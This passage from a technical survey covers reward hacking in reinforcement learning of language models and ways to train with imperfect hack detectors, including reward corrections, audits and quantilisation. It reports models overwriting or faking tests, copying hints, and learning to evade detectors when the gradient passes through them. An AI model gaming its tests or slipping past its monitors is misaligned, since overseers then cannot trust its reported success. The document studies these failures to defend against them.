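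### Penalties in the reward or in the loss

All the methods above change the reward. A trainer can also add the detector's score to the training loss and let the gradient pass through the detector into the policy. The update can then lower the score by changing the policy's activations, whether or not the response improves.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* compared the two approaches on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained on programming problems with an exploitable test system. The study's main detector, RET, condenses the model's activations into a few numbers and tracks how those numbers change from token to token. Before the training runs, it flagged all 278 hacks in a test set and 14 of 275 other responses, though ten of the 14 contained reasoning related to hacking.

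Four detectors were tested in the loss, with three runs each. The best, a version of RET, held hacking near zero in two runs and failed in the third. The other three detectors failed in every run. When RET or a simple linear probe changed the reward instead, hacking stayed near zero in all six runs, and the policies solved more problems without hacking than those trained without a detector.

However, changing the reward doesn't make a poor detector safe. A third detector also flagged ordinary text, and the researchers stopped its run at step 90 after the reward fell to zero.

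The reward method in this study uses two thresholds. Each token that scores above 0.5 receives −4 points, but the response loses its reward for passing only if at least 20 tokens score above 0.7. A brief false alarm therefore penalizes only a few tokens, and the rest of the response keeps its reward. The researchers chose the second threshold partly by looking at responses from a model that had already learned to hack, so a developer without such examples might choose a worse one.

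The thresholds stopped working when the detectors were part of the loss. By step 720, those detectors flagged none of the known hacks, even in the runs where hacking had stayed low. But one version of RET still almost always gave hacking tokens higher scores than other tokens. A new threshold might have let it flag hacks again, though the researchers did not test this.

Fel and colleagues found a similar loss. Their probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hacks and on honest work, fell from 98% to 57% when the gradient passed through the probe. It stayed at 87–90% when the probe's score changed only the reward. A newly trained probe recovered 97–98% in every case. In this task, the policies stopped hacking even when the gradient passed through the probe, so damage to a detector doesn't always lead to more hacking, though it does make later audits harder.

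### How long to test a setting

Short training runs can be misleading when a developer compares settings. Without any intervention, Wu and Tang's models began by overwriting the tests with checks that their own code then failed. Hacking fell after about ten steps because it earned no reward, and the models turned to honest solutions. After about 25 steps, they returned to hacking with tests that only printed a success message. A developer who stopped at step 20 could have attributed the temporary decline to a penalty that had no effect.

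Evasion can take longer to appear. Including RET in the loss kept hacking low for about 300 steps before most runs failed. Each promising combination of threshold and penalty therefore needs at least one run as long as the planned training, with audits during the run.

### A production recipe

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one company handles flags at a large scale. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning generated over 100 million attempts at tasks. For software engineering, the recipe works as follows:

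1. The trainer tests the submitted code in a separate environment, so the model cannot tamper with the one that assigns the reward. The developers also remove later commits and other files that could reveal the solution.
2. If the submission passes, a language-model judge examines the code and the tests for signs of hacking. A submission that the judge considers a successful hack receives zero reward.
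3. Other judges review groups of attempts at the same task. They look for suspicious successes, and for similar submissions that received different grades.
4. If no attempt succeeds, a judge investigates whether the task is hard, unclear or broken. If some succeed, another judge checks whether they exploited gaps in the tests, and whether the tests demand something that the task never mentioned.

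The first step removes some hacks without a detector. In the second step, the judge grades only passing submissions, so it cannot penalise honest failures. The group review can expose inconsistent grading, but it would miss a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Zero reward cannot deter hacking on tasks that the policy never solves, unless the judge is perfect. Reflection AI removed command-line tasks that a strong model failed to solve in several attempts, as well as those where an agent told to cheat succeeded. Both filters make the training less dependent on the judge. The description of the recipe doesn't include the judge's error rates or compare zero reward with other ways of using the judge's flags, so it doesn't show that zero reward is the best choice.

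## Correcting the reward for known error rates

Choosing a threshold and a penalty limits the damage from a detector's errors but leaves the errors in the reward. A developer who knows d and a from an audit can also adjust the reward values so that the errors cancel out on average. This idea comes from research on training classifiers on unreliable labels.

### Classifiers trained on flipped labels

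Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied two-class classification when some training labels are wrong. They assumed that the chance of a label being wrong depends only on the true label, so the errors are random in the sense used here. They showed how to rewrite any loss function, the score that training tries to minimise, so that its average over the noisy labels equals the original's average over the true ones.

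Suppose that a company trains a spam filter on labels that mark 20% of spam as ordinary mail and 5% of ordinary mail as spam. For a given email, let L_o be the filter's loss if the email is ordinary and L_s its loss if the email is spam. The corrected losses are

labelled ordinary: (0.80 · L_o − 0.05 · L_s) / 0.75

labelled spam: (0.95 · L_s − 0.20 · L_o) / 0.75

The divisor is 1 − 0.20 − 0.05, which is Youden's index for the labels. If the filter gives an ordinary email a 90% probability of being ordinary, a standard loss function gives L_o = 0.105 and L_s = 2.303. The corrected losses are then −0.041 if the email is labeled correctly and 2.889 if it is mislabeled. Both are far from the true loss, and one is negative, but an ordinary email is labeled correctly 95% of the time and mislabeled 5% of the time, so the average is 0.105, the true loss.

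### The correction for a reward of 0 or 1

Suppose that a flag cancels the reward, so a passing response earns 1 if the detector leaves it alone and 0 if the detector flags it. Let x and y be the values that should replace the 1 and the 0. Honest solutions should average 1 and hacks should average 0:

(1 − a)x + ay = 1

(1 − d)x + dy = 0

Solving the two equations gives x = d/J and y = −(1 − d)/J. If r is the observed reward, both values fit into one formula:

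corrected reward = (r − (1 − d)) / J

Without the correction, a hack's average reward is the miss rate, 1 − d. Subtracting the miss rate brings that average to zero, and dividing by J then restores the average gap between hacks and honest solutions to 1.

With 5% false alarms and 20% misses, J is 0.75, and the rewards become 1.07 and −0.27.

| Response | Unflagged | Flagged | Average before correction | Average after correction |
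|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Hack | 20% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The two corrected values differ by 1/J, or 1.33. If a pass is worth R, the correction is equivalent to a penalty of R/J on flagged passes plus a small bonus of aR/J on every pass. Under the earlier condition for a fixed penalty, R/J is also the penalty at which hacking stops increasing the expected reward on problems that the policy never solves.

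### Honest failures and rewards with several levels

The derivation covers only responses that pass the tests. The test result is enough to show that a failing response deserves 0, so its reward should stay at 0. If the trainer also gave −0.27 to failures, honest failures would earn less than hacks, which earn 0 on average, and training would favor hacking over failing honestly.

If failures keep a reward of 0, the average reward is s, the solve rate, for an honest attempt and 0 for a hack. Honest work then has the higher average reward on every problem the policy ever solves. Without the correction, cancelling flagged rewards at these error rates favours honest work only on problems where the solve rate is above 21%.

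Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought the method of Natarajan and colleagues to reinforcement learning and extended it to any finite number of reward levels. They arrange the error probabilities in a table C, called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true reward and a column for each observed one. If R lists the true rewards, the corrected rewards are

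C⁻¹ · R

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of the table. With two levels, this reproduces the formula above, and the table's determinant is J. The same calculation works if the rows are kinds of response.

| Kind of response | Passes, unflagged | Passes, flagged | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Hack | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Honest failure | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If we invert this table and set the target average rewards to 1, 0 and 0, the values for the three columns are 1.07, −0.27 and 0. A developer who wants hacks to rank below honest failures can set the target for hacks to −1, which changes the values to 1.13, −1.53 and 0. But a flag then lowers a passing response's reward by 2.67 points instead of 1.33, so each false alarm does twice as much harm.

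Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action, still finds the best policy when it learns from corrected rewards. In experiments with PPO on five Atari games, the correction raised the average score by 84.6% when the error rate was 10% and by 80.8% when it was 30%. In some settings, agents trained on corrected rewards did better than agents trained on the true rewards. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that the leftover noise encouraged useful exploration.

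One way to estimate the error rates during training is to observe the reward for the same action in the same state many times. This works only if the true reward for that action in that state never varies. It also suits games better than language models, which rarely write the same long response twice. Even if a model did repeat a response, many detectors would give the same verdict each time, right or wrong, so the repetition wouldn't reveal their errors.

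### Why the noise grows as J shrinks

The correction removes the bias from the reward but makes individual rewards noisier. The corrected reward has a variance of a(1 − a)/J² for an honest solution and d(1 − d)/J² for a hack. When the false alarm and miss rates are equal, both variances are (1/J² − 1)/4.

The table shows how quickly this grows. Its last column uses a result from El Mansouri and colleagues to calculate how many audited responses of each kind, legitimate and hack, are enough to guarantee an estimate within 20% of the true J with 95% confidence.

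| J | Unflagged reward | Flagged reward | Standard deviation | Audited responses of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 270 |
| 0.7 | 1.21 | −0.21 | 0.51 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 880 |
| 0.3 | 2.17 | −1.17 | 1.59 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 4.97 | 22,000 |

At J = 0.1, the noise in a single reward is about five times the difference that the reward should measure. Averaging over more responses reduces this noise, but slowly. To reach a standard error of 0.1, the trainer must average about 6 responses at J = 0.9 and about 2,500 at J = 0.1. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for one form of Q-learning grows at most in proportion to 1/J². They suggest using a weighted average of the corrected and uncorrected rewards, which reduces noise but adds some bias.

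The required number of audited hacks is a further obstacle, because hacks are rare early in training.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The corrected reward is the observed reward divided by J, minus a constant. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor 1/J. In a group of four with observed rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Corrected rewards of 1.07, 1.07, −0.27 and −0.27 give the same advantages. The correction changes the advantages only if J is negative, in which case it reverses their signs.

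A hack detector is a partial exception, because honest failures keep their reward of 0 and the group then contains three different values. In a group with one unflagged pass, one flagged pass and two failures, the flagged pass and the failures all have an advantage of −0.58 without the correction. With it, the flagged pass falls to −0.91 and the failures rise to −0.39. The correction has no effect in a group where every response passes.

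Dr. GRPO, the variant that omits the division, keeps the factor 1/J. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors shrink its average update to J times what correct rewards would produce, and that the correction restores the full size. Restoring it counteracts the loss of final accuracy they derive for training with a KL penalty.

However, if the whole run uses a single pair of error rates, the restored factor is the same for every prompt. Multiplying the reward part of the update by 1/J has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient β by J and the learning rate by 1/J. A developer who uses Dr. GRPO with a two-valued reward could therefore reproduce the correction by tuning those two settings, without a formula for correcting the reward. A fair test would compare the correction with an uncorrected run whose β and learning rate have been tuned.

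### Backward and forward corrections

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections for training language models. The backward correction turns the observed reward into an unbiased estimate of the true reward, as above, and requires both error rates. The forward correction reweights each response's contribution to the update and requires only the false-alarm rate.

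The second error rate drops out because adding the same number to every response's weight leaves the average update unchanged. Only the difference between honest solutions and hacks matters, and its size can be left to the learning rate. Weights of a for an unflagged response and −(1 − a) for a flagged one meet this requirement:

honest solution: (1 − a) · a − a · (1 − a) = 0

hack: (1 − d) · a − d · (1 − a) = −J

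With 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the weights are 0.05 for unflagged solutions and −0.95 for flagged ones. Honest solutions average 0 and hacks average −0.75, so the policy moves away from hacks. The weights are not divided by J, so they do not become very large when the detector is poor. Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction learned faster than the backward one and stayed stable under heavier noise.

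The false-alarm rate is also easier to estimate. Cai and colleagues use an appeal procedure, in which a small language model rechecks answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. For a hack detector, one could similarly recheck a sample of the flags and treat every unflagged response as legitimate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passing responses are hacks, and the detector flags 80 hacks and 45 honest solutions, leaving 875 responses unflagged. The estimated false-alarm rate is 45/(45 + 875) = 4.9%, close to the true 5%. Even if half of the responses were hacks, the estimate would be 4.2%. The small model's own mistakes would add to this error.

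Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The trainer has to apply both corrections after GRPO's normalisation, because the normalisation would otherwise cancel them.

Without a correction, noise may also damage skills unrelated to the training task. In the same experiments, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

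### Calibrating a reward model before training

El Mansouri and colleagues estimate both error rates once, before training starts:

1. Set aside 20% of the training problems, which have known answers.
2. Spoil half of the correct answers, by changing numbers in the maths or adding bugs to the code.
3. Run the reward model on all of them and count how often it rejects a correct answer or accepts a spoiled one.
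4. Train on the remaining problems, replacing each reward with its corrected value and subtracting the group mean.

For ordinary GRPO, a fifth step replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would have been if the rewards were correct. The trainer calculates the variance of the corrected rewards, subtracts the part that the detector's errors should have added, and divides by the square root of what remains.

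In small groups, that estimate is unreliable. Suppose all 16 responses in a group are honest solutions and the detector, with 5% false alarms and 20% misses, flags exactly one. This happens in about 37% of such groups. Ordinary GRPO gives the flagged solution an advantage of −3.87, and the corrected version gives it about −8.2. The remaining variance should be close to zero when every response is equally good, and it is, but dividing by it magnifies the single mistake.

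On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the calibration sample had 747 correct and 747 spoiled answers. El Mansouri and colleagues calculate that this sample size bounds the relative error in J at about 18% to 24%, depending on the reward model. That bound is cautious; the usual normal approximation gives about 6% to 10%. With Dr. GRPO, a small error in J hardly matters because it changes only the size of the updates. A more serious concern is that the spoiled answers are not the policy's own mistakes. A reward model may easily spot a changed number but still accept a plausible wrong argument, so the miss rate in training could be much higher.

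The table shows final accuracy with Dr. GRPO and three existing reward models. The first two score maths answers from GSM8K, and the third scores programs for APPS, a set of coding problems.

| Reward model | False alarms | Misses | J | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 32.4% | 21.6% | 0.46 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 32.4% | 21.6% | 0.46 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
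| AceMath-7B-RM | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 23.3% | 53.0% | 0.24 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 23.3% | 53.0% | 0.24 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

In the experiments with artificial errors, where the researchers knew the error rates exactly, the correction usually recovered only part of the loss. At J = 0.5, it raised Qwen3-0.6B from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% for correct rewards. The largest gain on maths came on the harder MATH problems at J = 0.3, where the correction restored 6.7 of the 27.4 points Qwen3-4B had lost.

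At J = 0.5, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 53.0% to 68.5%, above the 65.7% it reached with correct rewards. In theory, the correction can at best reproduce the average update from correct rewards, so removing the bias can't explain the extra points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which helps the model do well on new problems. The extra points could also be due to chance, as Gupta and Joshi list the paper among those whose central results rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

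Some of the paper's GRPO runs incidentally show how much accuracy can vary by chance. These runs used corrected rewards but kept the ordinary division by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction, so their advantages should have matched those of uncorrected runs. Yet their accuracy differed from that of the uncorrected runs by −3.7, +0.8 and −0.3 points. The paper presents the drop as evidence that the fifth step is necessary, but it looks more like variation between runs. The full correction gained 2.2 to 2.8 points in the same three comparisons.

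Even so, corrected training outperformed uncorrected training in all 25 comparisons in the paper's main results, which would be very unlikely by chance. The correction also helped when clipping was turned back on. This is fairly good evidence that the correction improves training on these tasks, but the size of each gain is uncertain, and better tuning of the uncorrected runs might have achieved some of it.

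### One average for different kinds of solution

An average false-alarm rate does not protect a solution that the detector flags more often than average. Suppose that the developer builds the correction for 5% false alarms and 20% misses, but the detector flags 20% of the solutions that use an unusual strategy. Those solutions average

0.80 × 1.07 − 0.20 × 0.27 = 0.80

A common solution with the expected 5% error rate averages a reward of 1.00 after the correction. Before it, the two solutions averaged 0.80 and 0.95, so the correction widened the gap from 0.15 to 0.20. Dividing by J enlarges every difference in reward, including those caused only by the detector's errors.

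Under a KL penalty, the wider gap makes the unusual strategy rarer. With Dr. GRPO, β = 0.1 and no failures, its odds relative to the common strategy settle at about 1/4.5 of their starting value without the correction and about 1/7.4 with it.

Estimating the rates separately for each problem would not remove this bias, because the unusual and the common strategy are answers to the same problem. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows for per-problem rates, and they suggest estimating them in future work. Within this kind of reward correction, only separate rates for each type of solution can remove the bias. For the unusual strategy, 20% false alarms and 20% misses give rewards of 1.33 for unflagged solutions and −0.33 for flagged ones, so its honest solutions average 1.00.

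Estimating a separate error rate for each type of solution requires many confirmed examples. Estimating a 20% false-alarm rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 confirmed solutions of that type. The trainer also has to recognise the type of every response during training to apply the right correction.

The miss rate also matters, because hacks can resemble the unusual strategy. If the detector misses half of these lookalikes instead of the assumed 20%, their average reward is 0.50 under the new values, up from 0.40 under the general correction. A developer who adjusts only the false-alarm rate for a type of strategy could therefore increase the reward for hacks that resemble it.

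### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Gupta and Joshi's survey describes one clear failure of these methods. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems whose answer keys contained the model's own wrong answers. They started with other researchers' dataset and removed the 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers that were or might have been correct.

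They then gave wrong keys to half of the problems and tested five algorithms that might handle these errors better than GRPO, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction. They supplied the forward correction with the true error rates, so poor estimates could not explain its results. None of the algorithms beat uncorrected GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark, and all ended 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO trained with correct keys. None of them solved more problems than uncorrected GRPO over repeated attempts.

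An average error rate can't correct for wrong answer keys. On a problem with a correct key, J is 1. On a problem with a wrong key, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches the key. If 30% of the model's wrong answers match, J on that problem is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and training pushes the model towards the mistake. The average of the two values is 0.35, which an ordinary noisy checker could also have. Dividing by 0.35 makes the push nearly three times stronger on both kinds of problem, including the push towards the mistake when the key is wrong.

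The model also learned these mistakes quickly because it already tended to make them. When every key was wrong, it earned 149% more reward on average than with correct keys, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

They found the same failure with mistakes made by people. BIRD is a dataset for training models to translate questions into database queries. In a sample of 600 BIRD problems, 372 (62%) had errors, which the researchers corrected by hand. Five models with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original sample than on the corrected one. With the forward correction, the models trained on the original sample still scored 5.1% to 16.3% lower, and GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with the correction than without it.

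Repairing the data was the only remedy that worked. These errors came from answer keys, not from a hack detector, and Zhu and Kang did not test El Mansouri and colleagues' method. But the calculation applies to any correction that uses one pair of rates, and the same problem arises if a detector consistently misses a hack that the policy already tends to use.

### Missed hacks that the policy can learn

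According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either GRPO correction against misses that a policy can learn to exploit. The formulas give little reason to expect the corrections to work in that case. They bring the average reward for hacks to zero by balancing the hacks the detector misses against the ones it catches. If the detector misses a particular hack every time, there are no catches of that hack to offset the misses.

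Such errors are common in practice. Zhang points out that real test suites repeat the same errors, whereas existing analyses of noisy rewards assume other kinds, such as a new random error each time. With a correction for 5% false alarms and 20% misses, a hack that always escapes the detector earns 1.07 on every attempt. Honest solutions average 1.00, and honest attempts average less because some fail. The hack already earned the most before the correction, which widens its lead over honest solutions from 0.05 to 0.07.

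For example, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase "reason step by". It started with a miss rate of about 14% and no false alarms. Correcting for these rates leaves the reward for accepted answers at exactly 1 and lowers the reward for rejected ones to −0.16, so a wrong answer containing the phrase would still earn as much as a correct answer.

Updating the error rates during training doesn't solve the problem. As the policy shifts towards the hacks that the detector misses, J falls and the correction multiplies the reward by a larger factor, from 1.3 at J = 0.75 to 20 at J = 0.05. The larger factor scales up all of the reward, including the reward for missed hacks. When J is near zero, an audit may not establish whether it is positive, and a correction with the wrong sign would reverse the training. At that point, the developer should stop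 the run and repair or replace the detector.

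## Training when the error rates are unknown

Corrections for known error rates don't help when an audit can't determine the rates, or when the rates change faster than anyone can measure them. Research on corrupted rewards addresses this harder case, in which some of the rewards are wrong and nobody knows which ones.

### A model of corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. In the paper's version, each state has two rewards, the one the designer intends and the one the agent sees.

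| Part of the model | Meaning | In training with a hack detector |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | The situation the agent is in | A finished response |
| Actions and transitions | What the agent can do, and where it leads | Writing tokens until the response is finished |
| True reward | What the designer wants to pay for s, from 0 to 1 | 1 for doing the intended task, otherwise 0 |
| Corruption function, C_s | The rule that turns the true reward of s into the one the agent sees | Turns 0 into 1 for a missed hack, and 1 into 0 for a false alarm |
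| Observed reward | C_s(true reward) | The reward after the tests and the detector have run |

The corruption function always gives the same result for the same state. This fits a rule that depends only on the text of a response better than it fits a probe, which uses the policy's activations. Those activations change as the policy learns, so the probe's output for the same response can change too. Everitt and colleagues leave corruption that changes over time as an open question.

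The measure of performance here is an agent's regret, or how much less true reward it collects than one that knew the true rewards from the start.

### Why no method works without assumptions

The paper's "no free lunch" theorem assumes that any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Under those assumptions, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

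The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead. The mirror world's corruption function cancels this change, so the agent sees the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so it cannot do well in both.

This is unsurprising because unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between what the agent sees and what the designer wants. The paper's second negative result is more relevant to hack detectors because it covers the case where only a few rewards are wrong.

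Suppose there are 1,000 ways to answer a problem, with true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 0.999. The observed rewards are all correct except that the worthless answer appears to earn 1, so only 0.1% of them are wrong. An optimiser that finds the highest observed reward will choose the worthless answer every time and earn a true reward of 0, while choosing at random would earn about 0.5 on average.

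An agent can perform almost as badly as possible even when it knows that only a few rewards are wrong. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones and knows that at most two are corrupt. Whichever state the agent prefers after seeing every reward, the evidence is consistent with that state being the worst and the state that looks worst being the best. In that case, the agent's average regret per step can reach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 1,000 such states, that is 0.999 out of a possible 1.

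Random noise does far less damage than a corrupted state. If the detector replaced the reward r with 1 − r in a random 10% of cases, an answer worth r would earn 0.1 + 0.8r on average. The best answer would still have the highest average, and more samples would make it easier to identify. With a corrupted state, more samples repeat the same wrong reward and strengthen the optimiser's wrong estimate.

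### Decoupled feedback

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other observations that could show the reward is inflated. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy, decoupled feedback, lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states.

If at most one of two states is corrupt, and the agent sees a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. If the agent can instead observe both rewards from either state, and sees the same 0 and 1 from each, those must be the true rewards, because any other values would require both states to be corrupt.

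If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward. If the agent uses this information well, its average regret shrinks to zero.

The `run_tests()` loophole is a clear case of a state's reward being observed from that same state, because the response supplies the function that grades it. Running the tests in a separate environment, as Reflection AI does, or having a human audit the response allows it to be checked from a safe state.

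The majority rule corresponds to using several detectors, and it requires most of them to classify each response correctly. Detectors that make the same mistake can outvote a correct one. Everitt and colleagues also point out that their assumption fits corruption that depends on where the agent observes from better than it fits a supervisor's systematic mistakes. Running the tests in a separate environment stops a response from tampering with them, but it doesn't make up for tests the developer forgot to write.

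### Quantilisation

The other remedy needs no extra feedback. A quantilising agent picks at random from the options whose observed reward is above a threshold δ, instead of taking the one with the highest. If good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one.

The guarantee assumes that at most q of the N states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful: for any δ, no more than a share δ of states earn less than δ. At least (1 − δ)N states then lie above the threshold, and at most q of these are worthless. The best choice of threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives

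average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is 0.968. At least 31 states lie above it, and the regret is at most 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the optimiser. The regret bound rises to 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and to 0.53 if 10% are.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one corrupt tile, which appeared to give a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs.

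| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

All three thresholds admit the same tiles, since the remaining tiles earn only 0.1. Random choice among the admitted tiles should give 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72. Most results are close to these values, but with one goal tile the higher thresholds did much worse, and the paper doesn't explain why. The regret bound doesn't strictly apply here, because most of the tiles are poor.

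For a language model, one could sample many responses from the starting model, keep the top-scoring tenth and train only on those. No kind of response could then become more than ten times as common as it was at the start. A hack that starts at 0.1% of responses and that the detector never flags would reach at most 1%. In the earlier calculation, where each training round doubled the odds of rewarded responses, a hack with the same starting share reached 80% after 12 rounds.

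The same limit applies to good solutions. An honest method that begins at 0.1% can reach at most 1%, even if nothing else solves the problem. A method that the detector wrongly flags may not make the top tenth at all. Quantilisation is therefore a poor choice for discovering something new. It also gives little protection against a hack that is already common, like the one in Fel and colleagues' task, which began at about 15%.

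The trainer also has to sample across different kinds of response. Everitt and colleagues warn that if many routes lead to one corrupt state, choosing at random among the best routes still ends there. Similarly, a thousand differently worded programs that all overwrite `run_tests()` are one option, and a trainer who counts them separately gains nothing from the randomness.

### When the hacked share grows

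Moya and colleagues reach similar conclusions for language models trained with a fixed, imperfect verifier. Their growth condition combines the hack bias and leakage described earlier. Let v_G, v_H and v_N be the directions of parameter change that most increase the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses, and let q now be the share of hacks among accepted responses. This share grows when

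(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + q · |v_H − v_G|² > 0

The first term is leakage and the second is hack bias. In a small simulation where the researchers could set both, leakage started at −1 and |v_H − v_G|² at 4. The condition is then 4q > 1, so hacks should become more common if they make up more than 25% of accepted responses. When hacks started at 50% of accepted responses, correctness fell throughout training. At 30%, correctness rose and later fell, and at 10% it kept rising. The verifier's reward rose in all three cases.

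The 25% threshold depends on the features of the rejected responses. When the researchers changed only those features, so that leakage started at −3, the threshold rose to 75% and the runs that started at 30% no longer declined. A developer can't calculate the threshold for a real run without knowing which accepted responses are hacks.

### What training records cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that no amount of logging fills this gap. Their argument resembles the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues. Suppose that the verifier accepts two kinds of response, A and B. In one world A is correct and B is a hack, and in the other it is the reverse. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training produces the same responses, gradients and updates. Three limits follow for any method that uses only this record:

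- **Detection:** an alarm goes off just as often when there are no hacks as when there are.
- **Identification:** for any accepted response, there is a possible world in which the method labels it wrongly at least half the time.
- **Control:** no method can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct responses, because an update that suppresses B is right in one world and wrong in the other.

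The third limit covers KL penalties, which restrict how far the policy moves but not whether it moves towards hacks. It also covers a penalty on the size of the reward gradient, which the researchers tested at four strengths. Stronger penalties made some updates safe in one world but made the same updates unsafe in the other.

These are limits on guarantees, and knowledge of the task can rule out one of the worlds. For example, a person or a judge model that reads a function containing only `pass` can tell that it doesn't find a median, but no one could tell that from a reward curve.

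### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues' remedy, projected audit correction, adds the missing information in five steps:

1. Sample responses, score them with the verifier and calculate the usual GRPO update.
2. Audit each accepted response with a known probability ρ.
3. Use the audited hacks to estimate which direction makes hacks more likely, giving each one a weight of 1/ρ to stand in for those that nobody audited.
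4. Remove the part of this direction that would change the overall acceptance rate.
5. Subtract what remains from the update.

Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so if the correction doesn't change the acceptance rate, any probability it takes from hacks must go to correct responses. The theorem requires audits that cover every hack the policy produces and a correction strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the verifier's reward. Audits that cover only some hacks can also work if the direction they reveal still points away from hacks in general.

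The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits using a lookup table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. The results table shows performance on new prompts after 20 rounds of 16 responses, averaged over five runs.

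| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, every accepted response audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Without step 4, every accepted response audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
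| Without step 4, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took 72 audits per run instead of 293 and worked almost as well. Most of the benefit came from the audits. Step 4 made learning faster (85.0% of responses were correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6% without it) but didn't improve the final result.

Without step 4, the method amounts to a penalty on every audited hack. Random audits act like a detector with a detection rate of ρ, no false alarms and purely random misses. They deter hacking when λρ > R(1 − s), by the earlier condition for a fixed penalty. At a solve rate of 35%, a 25% audit rate needs a penalty of 2.6R and a 1% rate needs 65R. Such large penalties don't hurt honest solutions if the auditor is always right, but they make updates noisy and any mistake by the auditor very damaging. An audit may be the only deterrent for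 a kind of hack that the detector never flags.

The experiment favoured the method in several ways. The audits were always correct, there was one obvious hack, and correct responses were already common. The researchers also scaled the correction to be at least as large as the ordinary update, so it didn't weaken when audits were scarce. Even in the setting with the fewest audits, they audited more than a fifth of all responses. At that rate, a run the size of Wong and colleagues' LeetCode experiment, with about 102,000 responses, would need roughly 23,000 audits.

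### When correct responses are also rejected

The analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. For a hack detector, this means no false alarms. Without that assumption, total correctness has another part:

correct = accepted − hacks + correct but rejected

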